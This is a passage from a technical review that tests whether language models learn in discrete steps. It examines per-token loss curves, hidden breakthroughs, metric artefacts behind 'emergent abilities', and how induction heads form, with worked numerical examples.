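Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a much smaller model, which had 19 million parameters and used all of them on every token. Across four combinations of training data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the rebuilt rate had an R² between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match.

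The quantization hypothesis predicts a spread in learning times similar to the one the study found in real text. If the mean loss falls as t^−β, it falls at a rate proportional to t^−(β+1). If each token's loss also drops quickly and by a similar amount, the number of tokens learned at step τ must be proportional to τ^−(β+1). The 2023 derivation gives the same result when learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency.

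However, a transition on one token does not by itself identify a quantum. A discrete skill should lower the loss on all the tokens that depend on it at around the same time, and Wang and colleagues did not group tokens by skill. Their formula also allows only one transition per token. They suggest that a token becomes easy once the model has learned the last regularity needed to predict it, whereas in the 2023 account of polygenic tokens, each quantum lowers the loss a little. If a token's loss fell in three stages, a single sigmoid would fit the largest stage or blend all three into one slow transition.

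### Transitions across data and model size

Wang and colleagues also ran the same analysis with the amount of data and model size on the horizontal axis. To vary the data, they trained a 290M mixture-of-experts model in 50 runs, on between 1 billion and 35 billion tokens. They searched for good training settings at each amount and built the curve from the best results. To vary model size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They measured size by the number of arithmetic operations per token, which ranged from 0.42 billion to 5 billion, because a mixture-of-experts model's parameter count overstates how much of the network is active.

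On both axes, the learning points had a long-tailed distribution, and the shared pulse again reproduced the rate at which the mean loss fell. The decomposition works on all three axes, but these two results are weaker evidence of abrupt learning than the one for training steps. Each point on a curve is a separately trained model, so differences between runs affect the curves again. Some of the 50 data runs tested different settings for the same amount of text, which left fewer than 50 distinct amounts for fitting a four-parameter curve. The models also covered only a twelvefold range of size, compared with about 340-fold for the Pythia models.

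### Whether the fits establish abrupt learning

The average of all the fitted sigmoids closely followed the true mean loss. This is a weak test of whether the individual fits were good, because errors on different tokens cancel out. Many other flexible curves, fitted to each token separately, would also reproduce the mean. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the sigmoid fitted individual tokens or what share of the million tokens it fitted well.

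Rebuilding the rate of fall is a stricter test because it ignores differences in shape between tokens. Its success suggests that the mean curve depends more on when the transitions happen than on their exact shape. But p(τ) and g both came from the same loss curves they were then used to explain, so the test did not predict new data. It could also succeed if the transitions were gradual, because wide pulses at different times would also add up to a smooth mean.

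The evidence that the pulses share a shape also comes from averages. In each of seven types of text, from general web pages to code, the average pulse had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. But single bumps with the same centre can score high even when their shapes differ. For example, two sigmoid pulses whose widths differ by a fifth still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Averaging many tokens would also hide individual curves with several stages or none.

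A sigmoid can also fit a gradual decline. It is nearly a step when λ is large, but its middle portion is almost a straight line when λ is small. A good fit is therefore evidence of an abrupt drop only if the transition is also narrow. Even if the loss falls in a straight line throughout training, a single step halfway through accounts for 75% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues inspected representative curves and rejected the idea that each token follows a power law, but they did not fit power laws or other smooth alternatives to individual tokens. They also display 50 further tokens, five "high-signal" examples from each of ten equal intervals of learning time. They chose these by a deterministic rule rather than by eye, and the examples do show that transitions can happen throughout training. But choosing high-signal tokens favours large, clean changes, so these examples can't show what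 the typical curve among a million tokens looks like.

Their evidence also does not rule out the first explanation, that the training process itself produces the power law. They argue that similar curves across seeds count against it, because the similarity means the behaviour comes from the tokens and not from noise in the optimiser. That is evidence against random noise, but not against a systematic effect of training, which would also repeat in every run.

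*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) describes such an effect. Language models use a function called softmax to convert their internal scores into probabilities. In a simplified model, softmax and the cross-entropy loss were enough to make the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time when the correct distribution put most of its probability on a few tokens. Halving the loss would then take eight times as many steps. The Pythia models' predictions were peaked enough for this mechanism to apply, and their loss followed the same power law. A power law in training time can therefore arise without a model learning many separate skills one after another.

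### How the time axis changes the apparent sharpness

Whether a curve looks abrupt also depends on how the researcher draws the horizontal axis. On an ordinary axis, every step takes up the same width. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase does, so the first 1,000 steps take up as much room as everything from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000. Consider an invented token whose loss, in bits, after t steps is

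ℓ(t) = 1 + 6/(1 + t/1,000)

| Step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.94 | 6.45 | 4.00 | 1.55 | 1.06 |

These five points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, where the curve is a perfect sigmoid with a plateau near 7 bits, a drop around step 1,000 and a second plateau near 1 bit. On a linear axis, there is no first plateau. The loss falls fastest at the first step and more slowly at each later step. Learning appears to start late only because the logarithmic axis stretches the earliest steps.

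The axis can even reverse which of two curves looks sharper. The token above completes the middle 80% of its fall between steps 111 and 9,000. Suppose that on a second token the same portion of the fall happens between steps 90,000 and 110,000. In a run as long as Pythia's, with 143,000 steps, their transitions take up these shares of the plot:

| Token | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis from step 1 |
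|---|---|---|
| Early | 6% | 37% |
| Late | 14% | 2% |

Whether a sigmoid on a logarithmic axis counts as a discrete event therefore depends on its sharpness as well as its shape. With λ = 1 on a natural-logarithm axis, as for the early token, the middle 80% of the fall takes an 81-fold increase in the number of steps, compared with a 1.6-fold increase when λ = 10. Well past the transition's midpoint, the loss still to be removed falls approximately as a power law, t^−λ. Someone who saw only the early token's late checkpoints could therefore reasonably describe its loss curve as a smooth power law.

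Wang and colleagues write their formula in terms of the axis value and never mention taking logarithms. Their median λ of 0.313 would also make little sense on a natural-logarithm axis, because the typical transition would then need more than a million-fold increase in steps. So they probably used a linear axis, and their plateaus are probably not the kind that a logarithmic axis creates.

In the solvable model by Nam and colleagues, a skill that takes ten times as long to appear also takes ten times as long to rise, so late transitions are wider on a linear time axis. Wang and colleagues instead found pulses of similar shape at all learning times. If that holds for individual tokens, the late transitions are short compared with the wait before them, which makes them better candidates for discrete learning than the early ones. It also means that learning in Wang and colleagues' model did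 not follow the solvable model's timing. But without the unit of λ, we can't tell how short the late transitions were.

### What changing the training data adds

The clearest transitions in the study come from an artificial task. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by 23. Each expression had a difficulty level from 1 to 10 based on its length, and only the answer token counted towards the loss. Except on the easiest expressions, the loss on most examples started near 3.1 nats, the level expected from guessing among 23 answers, stayed there for a while and then fell close to zero.

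When all difficulty levels were equally common, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, so the shape of the mean curve depended on the mix of examples. Wang and colleagues then resumed training from a checkpoint and gave more weight to examples that an earlier run had learned soon after that point. The model reached a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times as fast, with the larger gains later in training. Most of the affected examples were learned earlier than before, but the peak speed of their transitions hardly changed. This is good evidence that, in this task, the timing of a transition can change without changing its sharpness.

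The gains on language were much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated learning times for one billion tokens with a 290M model, then gave more weight to passages where many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster. In another experiment, they described the loss on each passage with a smooth power law, predicted which passages would improve most, and obtained a speedup of about 1.12 times. This second result doesn't contradict the sigmoid account, because the set-ups differed and a passage averages over many tokens. But it does mean that the speedups aren't evidence of abrupt drops, since training on whatever a model is currently improving at could help whether the improvement is abrupt or gradual.

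### The variety of real training curves

The curves look less uniform in Michaud's January 2026 essay, which includes interactive plots of the loss on individual tokens during Pythia training. Some curves drop sharply, some fall gradually, and others rise.

The loss on a token can rise because the model has learned something that helps it predict other text. Suppose a text mentions the musical *Once Upon a Mattress*. As a model learns the phrase "once upon a time", it gives more probability to "time" and less to "mattress", so its loss on "mattress" rises. If it later learns the musical's title, the loss falls again. Each change could be abrupt, but a single sigmoid can't fit both a rise and a fall.

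*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches a different conclusion from Wang and colleagues. The experiments used OLMo-2, an openly published language model, trained with several token budgets. The loss curves for individual tokens varied widely, were often noisy, and shared no obvious mathematical form, but power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. The mean loss followed the familiar power law only when it was taken over enough tokens, and the fit improved rapidly as more tokens were included.

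Both studies find that the mean loss curve is much more regular than the single-token curves, but they differ on whether the single-token curves are mostly steps. Noise could explain part of the difference, since a power law and a wide sigmoid can both fit a jagged decline acceptably. The range of checkpoints could also contribute, because if a token's loss drops early, later checkpoints show only a slowly falling tail. Wang and colleagues have published their loss curves and code, so other researchers could fit both functions to the same tokens and compare how well each predicts held-out checkpoints.

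## Can a loss curve hide steps or hide gradual progress?

The shape of a token's loss curve may not show how the model learned. Both sides of the disagreement over whether these curves are steps or power laws assume that it does. The loss on one token can fall smoothly because several sudden changes overlap or cancel out. It can also drop suddenly after long, steady progress inside the network that didn't affect its predictions. The same model outputs can also produce a smooth curve on one measure and a jump on another.

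### Splitting up the loss on one token

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes that are hidden in the ordinary loss on a token. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in parameter space. A direction is a fixed combination of parameter changes, such as raising one parameter by two units while lowering another by one. Training moves the network along many directions at once, and the ordinary loss shows only their combined effect. The method is aimed at polygenic tokens, which use several skills. If each skill depends on movement in its own direction, POLCA should show three separate drops for a token that uses three skills.

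Kangaslahti and colleagues first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, which is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They remove any overlap with the directions they already have, so that all of them are at right angles, and add the new one to the list. Along some high-curvature directions, the parameters swing back and forth without lasting improvement, so the method discards every direction along which the mean loss rises over the whole run.

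The second step is to work out how much each direction contributed to each token. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the contribution of a direction b to the loss on a token x is approximately

(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b)

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose that a token's loss falls by 3 bits per unit along one direction and rises by 4 bits per unit along another, and that the parameters move 0.2 units along the first and 0.1 along the second. The first direction then lowers the loss by 0.6 bits and the second raises it by 0.4, while the ordinary loss falls by only 0.2. Adding up these contributions from the start of training gives a separate curve for every pair of token and direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call the projected loss.

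Finally, they cluster the curves for each direction separately. They drop tokens whose projected loss rose along that direction and group the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. A token can therefore belong to different groups along different directions.

### Carrying digits and English grammar

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a task with known skills. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on 5,000 answer digits. They labelled each digit by its position and whether the addition carried a 1 into it.

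Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions quite well but did not separate out the tokens that involved a carry. In the best cluster, only 51.4% of the tokens did. With random digits, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the cluster was hardly better than a random sample of those digits. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the tokens involved a carry. An older method that divides the loss among individual parameters instead of directions reached 79.2%.

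To count hidden breakthroughs, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the step at which each curve accelerated most and averaged these steps within each cluster. They called a breakthrough hidden if the average came after step 1,000, when the ordinary mean loss had levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

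However, the definition measures when a curve changes, not how abruptly. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so a cluster could qualify without any sharp drop. The plotted curves are stronger evidence of abrupt change. For carrying, the projected loss changed much more visibly than the ordinary loss on the same tokens.

In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and discarded four because the mean loss rose along them. On 22 of the remaining 26 directions, at least one cluster could be described simply by the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them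 moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

Several of these clusters changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing multi-token nouns, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

The English result is harder to check than the arithmetic one because there is no list of the skills the model was supposed to learn. Kangaslahti and colleagues also refined the automatic labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. Even when a grammatical description fits the tokens in a cluster, the model may not treat what they have in common as a single skill.

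### How much depends on the chosen directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with other sets of directions:

| Directions | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| High curvature | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| High curvature, checkpoints shuffled | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| None (ordinary loss) | 51.4% | 0% |

Searching random directions found the carrying group almost as well as searching the carefully chosen ones, although the purest cluster included fewer of the carries. This suggests that training affects tokens with a carry in some common way. Part of the advantage over ordinary loss could come from searching many directions, which produces more clusters from which to pick the purest.

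The hidden breakthroughs nearly disappeared with random directions, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 2 bits early in training, and movement along a second lowers it by another 2 bits much later. With these directions as axes, each projected curve has one step. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, each curve falls by 1 bit at each of those times. A random direction captures a small share of many steps, so its curve is smoother.

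A step in the projected loss therefore depends on both the model and the chosen axes, so counting these steps is not a way to count quanta. Choosing axes with high curvature is sensible, but Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question and note that one direction could mix several concepts. They also chose the directions and clustering settings that worked best on the arithmetic task, so the figures for that task are somewhat inflated.

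They conclude that a breakthrough indicates a naturally discrete concept, which a model has either learned or not. That goes further than their evidence, because if a token's ordinary loss falls smoothly, the model's prediction of that token improves smoothly, whatever happens along separate directions. So a hidden breakthrough is better evidence for a quantum as a part of the network than as an all-or-nothing ability to predict something.

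It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Finding the high-curvature directions takes a lot of compute, and the projected curves require frequent checkpoints.

### Progress during a plateau

An abrupt curve can be misleading too. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied single sparse parity tasks, which Michaud and colleagues later combined into multitask sparse parity. The network must find which k of n input bits determine the answer. Many kinds of network solved small versions with up to 30 bits, and in most of them the error stayed near chance for a long time, then fell rapidly.

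Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that nothing useful happens during the plateau and that the randomness of training pushes the parameters around until they land on the solution. If training worked this way, some runs should succeed very early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success depended strongly on the initial parameters but little on the training examples that followed. Widening the network also did not bring the speedup expected from running many random searches in parallel.

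Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal about the relevant bits from the beginning. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the k relevant bits. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the answer multiplied by that bit, which is a product of k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant, because it cancels, and k + 1 bits otherwise. An untrained neuron responds to something simple, such as whether most of the bits are positive, and this correlates slightly more strongly with products of fewer bits. The relevant weights therefore receive slightly larger updates.

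For a neuron that starts with equal weights on all bits, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2). With n = 25 bits, of which k = 4 are relevant, it is around 1/125, and detecting it takes roughly 16,000 examples. Training amplifies this difference until the relevant bits dominate.

Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network to show why its predictions hardly improve in the meantime. The network divides the input into k sections with one relevant bit each, takes a weighted sum of each section and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three sections and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, where t = 1 is the moment the network becomes perfect. For sections of about 10,000 bits, their formula for the error gives approximately:

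| Time elapsed | 0% | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant weight | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Error | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 34.1% | 6.5% |

The irrelevant bits in each section add noise with a typical size of 100, so the relevant weight has to approach that size before it affects many answers. After 90% of the time, the weight has grown tenfold but the error has barely moved. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat.

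"Learned or not learned" thus describes these networks' predictions fairly well, but not their parameters. A model can make progress towards a skill while its token loss curve is flat, so researchers who looked only at the curve would date the start of learning far too late.

Some networks also improved on parity without a plateau. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and a polynomial in place of the usual activation function, the error fell in a roughly straight line from the start, even though parity is about as close to an all-or-nothing problem as a task can be. This counts against Michaud and colleagues' view that discreteness lies entirely in the prediction problem. Barak and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to language and whether language contains subtasks like parity.

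### Whether accuracy creates the jumps

Much of the interest in sudden learning came from benchmarks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Researchers called these jumps emergent abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of them came from how researchers scored the answers.

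Their main example is accuracy on answers that consist of several tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, steady progress on single tokens has this effect:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
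| Chance of a fully correct answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls evenly until the last model, while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, each of the first two models would probably score exactly zero, which makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models were above chance.

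They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had marked by hand appeared under just two measures. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

The second measure can create a jump even on a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and a benchmark counts a success only above some threshold, the result switches from 0 to 1 at one size. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice measure with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities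 and the right answer.

This is a strong argument against inferring discrete skills from accuracy, but it is not evidence that learning is gradual. Average edit distance combines many tokens and questions, and the quantization hypothesis also predicts that such an average will be smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and called the quantization hypothesis very interesting and worth further study.

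A smoother measure may also track something other than the ability in question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what a measure shows about mastery of the task. A model that adds digits but never carries will earn a good deal of partial credit for correct digits, although it cannot add.

Token loss curves mostly avoid making gradual progress look abrupt, because the loss has no threshold and is measured on one token at a time. If the log-odds of the correct token rise at a constant rate, its probability follows an S-shaped curve and seems to jump, while the loss falls in almost a straight line before levelling off near zero. An abrupt drop in loss on a single token is therefore harder to dismiss as an artifact of the measure than an abrupt rise in accuracy, or even in probability.

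### Two abilities behind one smooth curve

Continuous measures can make separate abilities look like one smooth improvement. On a multiple-choice question, for example, models could first give more probability to all the listed answers as they get larger, and only at still larger sizes separate the correct answer from the others. The probability of the correct answer would then improve before any model could distinguish it from the other listed answers.

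To see how this works, let m be the total probability a model gives to the listed answers and s the share of that total on the correct one. The probability of the correct answer is m × s, and the loss splits into two parts:

loss = −log m − log s

The first part falls as the model learns that one of the listed answers must come next. The second falls as it learns to choose between them. Here are four invented models of increasing size on a question with four options:

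| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on all four answers (m) | 4% | 40% | 96% | 99% |
| Share on the correct answer (s) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 1% | 10% | 24% | 79% |
| Loss in bits | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The loss falls from each model to the next, even though models A, B and C are all guessing. The largest drop, from A to B, does not come from knowing the answer. Accuracy would stay at chance through model C and rise at model D, so in this example accuracy is a better guide than loss to when the knowledge appears.

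A smooth curve for the correct answer's probability therefore doesn't rule out a later jump in the ability to choose. But the example doesn't show that this ability arrives abruptly, because s could rise gradually across models between C and D. Researchers can check by measuring s directly. If s stayed flat and then rose sharply, that would be much better evidence of a discrete step than accuracy alone.

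Some later results show delayed improvement even on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar collection of exam questions in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the model's general training loss fell below a certain value. The threshold built into accuracy cannot explain this shared turning point, because the other two measures are continuous.

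Still, that turning point more plausibly comes from learning a general skill that all the questions require, such as connecting each letter to the answer it stands for, than from learning the material the exams test. Both exams cover many subjects, and a model is unlikely to learn the facts behind all of them at once.

In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some random seeds led to success and others to failure. To check whether exact-match scoring had produced these two clusters, the researchers replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer. This measure can't create a jump, because it never changes faster than the loss on the fastest-changing token. The runs still formed separate clusters.

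*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the evidence from BIG-Bench. It lists tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, so they score 8.5. This is below the cut-off for emergence, although the step from 20% to 90% looks like a clear jump.

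*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point in training. Because the measures agree, the changes are unlikely to be a scoring artefact. But a single change in the model's output could move all of them together, and they don't identify which skill the model learned.

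*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the metric, prompt or data subset changes, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. Loss curves can't establish the mechanism, which requires finding the relevant component inside the network and tracking its development through training.

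## Is the induction head a discrete skill?

The induction head is the best-known candidate for a quantum, and researchers have followed its development more closely than that of any other component. It does one recognisable job and seems to form suddenly. Researchers can also find it inside the network, so they don't have to infer everything about it from the loss.

### How the circuit works

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. A head "attends to" the positions that get the most weight. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and later layers can use the output of earlier layers.

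Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. To continue the pattern, the model has to predict C. Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. The position of C now contains a record that B came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, B, with these records. The record at C matches, so the head attends to C and raises its score as the next token.

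The procedure works for any tokens, even in sequences that never occurred in training. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to carry it out, because a first-layer head can only compare the tokens themselves, and nothing about the token C shows that B came before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot rely on having memorised which tokens usually go together.

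The prefix-matching score measures the first of these properties. For a random sequence of n tokens followed by an exact copy, it is

(1/n) × Σ (attention from position i to position i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

In A B C A B C, for example, n is 3, and the A in position 4 should attend to the B in position 2. A score of 1 means all of the head's attention goes to the right tokens. Researchers typically use 50 random tokens.

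The in-context learning score is the whole model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is normally negative, because models predict better with more context. A score of −0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

### The sudden change in 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Some were small models with one to six layers, and others had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training and then stayed there. The change came at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the larger models and 1 to 3 billion in the small ones.

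The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose in the same period. The mean loss also fell faster for a short time, producing a visible bump in an otherwise regular loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The loss on individual tokens changed as one would expect if the models had learned to copy. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the loss on the end of "Dursleys" fell because the name had appeared before. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". Most of the large changes in the passage involved repeated text. Olsson and colleagues present this as an anecdote, but it connects changes on many tokens to one skill, which the loss curve of a single token does not.

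They also changed the architecture to make induction easier. A head computes where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. In the altered models, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, so a single layer was enough for induction. The altered one-layer models went through the sudden change, and the altered two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

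In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is strong evidence that the heads caused it. Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on the large models. They acknowledge that those models might have learned a general ability to combine layers at that point, which would enable other mechanisms as well as induction.

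### How abrupt the formation is

The evidence for a sudden change is best in the small models. Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so about 40 snapshots cover the range from 1 to 3 billion tokens. The learning rate also stopped rising in this range, at 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models showed no sudden change, so the learning-rate schedule alone can't explain the change.

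The larger models had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, at intervals that doubled. For most of them, just one snapshot fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The Pythia checkpoints are not much better, because those nearest the change are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained many small models on 1 billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per run. In a model with 125 million parameters, the prefix-matching score rose abruptly, and at about the same time the correct token moved sharply up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Accuracy improved slightly later because it counts only the top-ranked token.

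However, the steepness of the rise depended on the training set-up. Aoyama and colleagues fitted straight segments to each score curve and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. After the bend, the score rose more slowly in models trained on shorter passages or on text with fewer repeated word pairs. No induction heads formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer. The same skill can therefore appear abruptly or more gradually.

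Some evidence also suggests a gradual build-up before the jump. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), researchers estimated which training examples most influenced the formation of induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over training, although the induction score rose sharply in one short period. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period.

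They conclude that training contributes steadily until the amount of text reaches a threshold. This resembles the parity networks that Barak and colleagues studied, whose parameters improved long before their predictions did. But an even spread of influential examples is indirect evidence, because it doesn't measure how complete the circuit was at each step.

### A skill built from several parts

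Michaud and colleagues defined a quantum as an indivisible module, and the induction circuit does not fit that definition. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divided it into three parts that a network has to learn:

- **Recording:** an earlier head attends to the previous token and writes down what it was.
- **Matching:** the induction head finds the record that matches the current token.
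- **Copying:** the induction head turns the token it has found into a prediction.

Researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on a task that requires induction. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another image of one of the two characters. The labels were randomly reassigned for every input, so the network could only answer reliably by finding the matching character and copying its label. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the network had learned only to choose between the two labels in the input, then rose to almost 100%.

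To find out why the rise was sudden, Singh and colleagues supplied some parts of the circuit in working order from the start and left the network to learn the rest:

| Parts supplied | Parts left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recording, matching, copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Recording | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
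| Copying | Recording, matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| Recording, matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Recording, copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

A single part on its own was learned almost smoothly, while combinations of parts produced a plateau and a sudden fall. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the circuit works perfectly when their product is 1. If training reduces the squared error, a grows at a rate of

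b × c × (1 − abc)

When all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are strong, and then all three improve quickly together. The solvable model by Nam and colleagues produces abrupt learning in a similar way.

The circuit could still be one skill in terms of prediction, because matching does little to improve predictions without something to match and copy. But in ordinary text, a previous-token head probably also helps the model recognise common phrases, which would make it useful before the induction head exists. It would then be unclear whether to count the circuit as one quantum or two.

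Another difficulty is that several heads can perform induction. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The network reached about 98% accuracy without the strongest head, and about the same with that head alone. Any of the eight could learn the task when the others were switched off throughout training, although this took longer. Three previous-token heads also supplied information to several induction heads, so the circuit didn't consist of one-to-one pairs.

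Large language models have many such heads too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B, or about 30, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3. Some scored as high as 0.98, but there is no natural cut-off, so the number of induction heads depends on the threshold chosen.

One head can also take part in several skills. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and helped translate between English, French and German. Another head helped sort phrases such as "April frog" and "blue cherry" into categories by attending to earlier examples of the same kind. About 65% of its attention went to the correct examples.

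A replication published alongside the 2022 paper also found that exact copying was only part of what the heads did. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention pattern of an induction head in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attended to exact matches of the current token and to the first token of the text. This recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. Matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

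Conversely, different circuits can perform the same skill. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 used token positions instead of a record of each token's predecessor. An earlier head found where the current token had last occurred, and the induction head attended to the position after it. So the skill of continuing a repeated sequence is easier to define than the module that performs it.

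### Timing across model sizes

If how often a common skill is used determines when a model learns it, models of different sizes should learn it at about the same point in the same training data. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Pythia family in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and task performance in models of up to 12 billion.

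In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Other specialised heads formed at similar times across model sizes, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task they help with. One such head is the name-mover head, which helps a model complete "When Anna and Tom met, Anna gave a book to" with "Tom". Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. On the task with names, the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model.

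Tigges and colleagues see this agreement in timing as evidence for the quantization hypothesis, since all the models saw the same data and therefore the same skill frequencies. The agreement is approximate, because the nearest checkpoints are a factor of two apart. The Pythia models also had the same data order, batch size and passage length, any of which could have kept the timing similar.

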